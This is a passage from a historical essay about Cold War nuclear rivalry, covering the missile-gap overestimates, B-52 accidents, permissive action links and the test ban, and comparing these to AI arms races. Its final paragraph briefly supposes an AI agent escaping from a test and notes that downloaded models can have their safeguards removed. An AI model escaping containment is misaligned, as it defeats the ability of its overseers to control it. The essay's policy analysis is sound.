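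The American project certainly enlarged the Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium, and wrote to Stalin that this meant somebody was working on a bomb. Stalin approved a small project, which spies supplied with American designs, and made it a national priority after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

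### Why Americans believed in a missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. It launched Sputnik in October. In November American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. Since the United States planned to have far fewer, politicians began to talk about a "missile gap".

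In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies and declassified records, Bird and Bird show how wrong the forecasts were. The table compares a forecast the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

| | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
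| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account the collection reprints, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. It forecast about 500 within a few years, roughly the number it thought the Soviets would need to attack the main American targets. CIA economists then worked out from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory was making them in batches of five rather than ten. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence gave up its bomber forecast but reused the figure of 500 as a forecast of Soviet missiles.

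The American overestimate of Soviet missiles lasted partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely. It needed a huge launch site and a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long, so the Soviets built only a few and worked on a better model. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed deployment would follow.

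It was also hard to prove that the missiles didn't exist. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force replied that American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who ought to have left some trace. More flights might have settled the matter sooner, but President Eisenhower had stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the dispute, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. The flights over Soviet territory ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

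Each armed service had an interest in the estimate of Soviet missile strength. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would control. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, that the CIA was underestimating Soviet tests. The Army and Navy made much lower forecasts, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so their greater accuracy isn't proof of better judgement. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the alarm without causing it. The agency had a reputation to protect, but Sputnik had frightened Congress and the public as well as the analysts.

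Better evidence ended the dispute. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said that Khrushchev was bluffing. More satellite photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites had no missiles. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of that September's estimate, gives 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and still expected about 250 by mid-1963. (Belfield and Ruhl quote the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four ICBMs, but that number matches the later analysis rather than the estimate itself.)

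Eisenhower had already given the Atlas ICBM top priority in 1955, before fears of a missile gap took hold. Those fears brought more money and urgency to American missile programmes, and the build-up continued after Washington learned that the Soviets were behind. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, McNamara (1967) counted 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 missile launchers on submarines. He argued that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case". He also admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that its build-up had affected what the Soviets built. Many historians think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

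### Accidents with weapons meant to deter an attack

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons (six million tons of TNT), but the yield was 15 megatons. The usual explanation is that they thought one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but its later *Castle BRAVO at 70* gives a total of just over 230, including the Americans. The fallout overexposed some 665 islanders to radiation and contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September of a liver disease that radiation may have aggravated.

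The mistaken forecast of the explosion looks more like a scientific error than a result of haste, but efforts to keep secrets from the Soviet Union made the consequences worse. The US Navy had declared a danger area around Bikini to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. The fishing boat was 14 miles outside it and had received no warning of the test. American specialists then refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. When India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union might break such an agreement and catch up.

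Because it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground, the US Strategic Air Command also regularly kept B-52s in the air with hydrogen bombs on board from about 1960. In January 1961, one of these B-52s broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded, in a memorandum declassified decades later, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

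On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third landed in the sea, and the navy took almost three months to recover it. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on another B-52 near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. One crew member died when the plane crashed on the sea ice, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated.

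Without a Soviet threat, the United States would have had no reason to keep the bombers flying, so rivalry clearly caused these risks. But the flights continued for more than six years after American estimates stopped showing a missile gap. The accident at Palomares led the Pentagon to cut the number of flights, and the one at Thule led it to end them. By then missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack, so the country gave up little by keeping its bombs on the ground.

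Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used declassified records and interviews to test two theories about how organisations handle dangerous technology. The first is that training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can prevent almost all serious accidents. The second is that some accidents are unavoidable in a complicated system where one fault quickly leads to the next, and that backup systems can cause new ones. Sagan found more support for the second theory.

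The B-52 that crashed near Thule is one of his examples. It was watching the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet strike. But this precaution against false alarms could have caused one. If the bomber had crashed into the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and detected a nuclear blast, just as they would in an attack.

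During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that commanders often blamed individuals and kept accidents secret, which made it harder to learn from them. None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, so defenders of the first theory can reply that the safeguards held, though it isn't possible to tell from Sagan's records how much of this was luck.

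### Safety measures that enemies accepted

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. The locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The main worry was that allied soldiers, or a rogue officer, might use a weapon without the president's permission. Some commanders disliked the locks because they feared a delay in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command later set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force denied this.

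An accidental Soviet launch could also have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly to inform the Soviets, and scientists discussed the idea with Soviet colleagues. Sharing the principle revealed little about how to build a better bomb. Little public evidence shows how far these exchanges changed Soviet practice, and the Soviet leadership already had strict controls on its weapons. In the 1990s the United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks because the details could have revealed too much about American weapons.

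The Cuban crisis had also shown that messages between the two leaders could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened that August. Also in August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public anger over Castle Bravo had helped start the campaign for a test ban.

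The treaty reduced fallout more than it slowed the arms race. Tests could continue underground because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. According to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*, McNamara assured senators that the treaty was "a product of Western strength" and warned them against relaxing their defences. The locks, the hotline and the treaty all left each side able to destroy the other, which made them much easier to accept than a limit on the number of missiles. The two countries didn't agree on such a limit until 1972.

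### Whether past false alarms justify suspicion

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to argue that officials should be suspicious of claims of a new arms race. In both cases, talented people wrongly believed they were behind and rushed to build weapons that have endangered everyone since. This mistake may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to inspect than missiles. They cite the AI specialist Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

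They concede that not every rush to build a weapon was a mistake, and that the scientists of 1942 were right to act on what they knew. They recommend better intelligence, soberly assessed. But the discovery in Strasbourg didn't stop the Manhattan Project, and the estimate of September 1961 didn't stop the missile build-up. By the time good evidence arrives, a programme usually has a budget, a workforce and other reasons to continue.

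Two false alarms also can't show how often such fears are wrong. In September 1949, a few weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still estimated that a Soviet bomb would most likely appear in 1953. The estimate that dispelled fears of a missile gap also counted about 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1968 fiscal year, compared with 514 to 582 in the 1965 intelligence estimate. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American forecasts since the missile gap had usually been too low.

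Restraint might not have worked either. Some of the American government's scientific advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would hold back too. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. During an informal pause in testing that began in 1958, the Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests, and it resumed testing without warning in September 1961, much as the Joint Chiefs had predicted. The United States lost little from the pause, since it tested again within two weeks.

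As Jervis points out, a state can wait for clear evidence only if it could survive being wrong. In 1942 a German monopoly on the bomb could have lost the Allies the war, while an unnecessary American project seemed likely to waste mainly money. By 1961 the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it could have waited another year for more satellite photographs before deciding how many missiles to build. Doubting a claimed race is therefore safest for a country that could survive being wrong for a while. Whether a country could do so with AI depends on whether a lead would be decisive, which is also the main issue in the dispute over whether the United States and China are racing at all. Belfield and Ruhl's reassurance about American superiority dates from 2022, when Chinese models were further behind.

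### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned their nuclear weapons and decided where to keep them. After Thule, the American government could end the bomber flights by ordering its own air force to stop. Private companies own most frontier AI models and compete with other companies in the same country, so a government that wants them to stop needs a law, a contract or an improvised measure such as the American order of June 2026. State ownership also had drawbacks for safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs and was responsible for informing the public about the dangers of fallout, and its chairman gave a misleading press conference after Castle Bravo.

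Other countries can detect nuclear tests, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust across borders and a large one underground shakes the earth. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that in earlier arms races, people could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. The missile gap shows that this works only if somebody can get close enough to count. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the picture won't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. An agreement to stop training would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, a kind of access the nuclear powers failed to agree on in 1963.

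Hydrogen bombs had little use outside the armed forces, so limiting them cost the economy almost nothing. Companies, hospitals and schools use AI, and a limit strict enough to prevent a dangerous model might also delay useful ones, so many more people have a reason to oppose it. However, customers may also push for safety, because they can refuse to buy an unreliable model. The villagers of Palomares, Spain, where hydrogen bombs fell after a US bomber crashed in 1966, had no such influence over the safety of the weapons.

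Permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, are hard to replicate in AI. The weapon stays in military custody, whereas people who download an AI model can often remove its safeguards. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for helping a rival with safety, but warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. It suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be safer. Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel of this kind in September 2026. Even incident reports can reveal an AI system's capabilities, for example by explaining in full how an agent escaped from a test.
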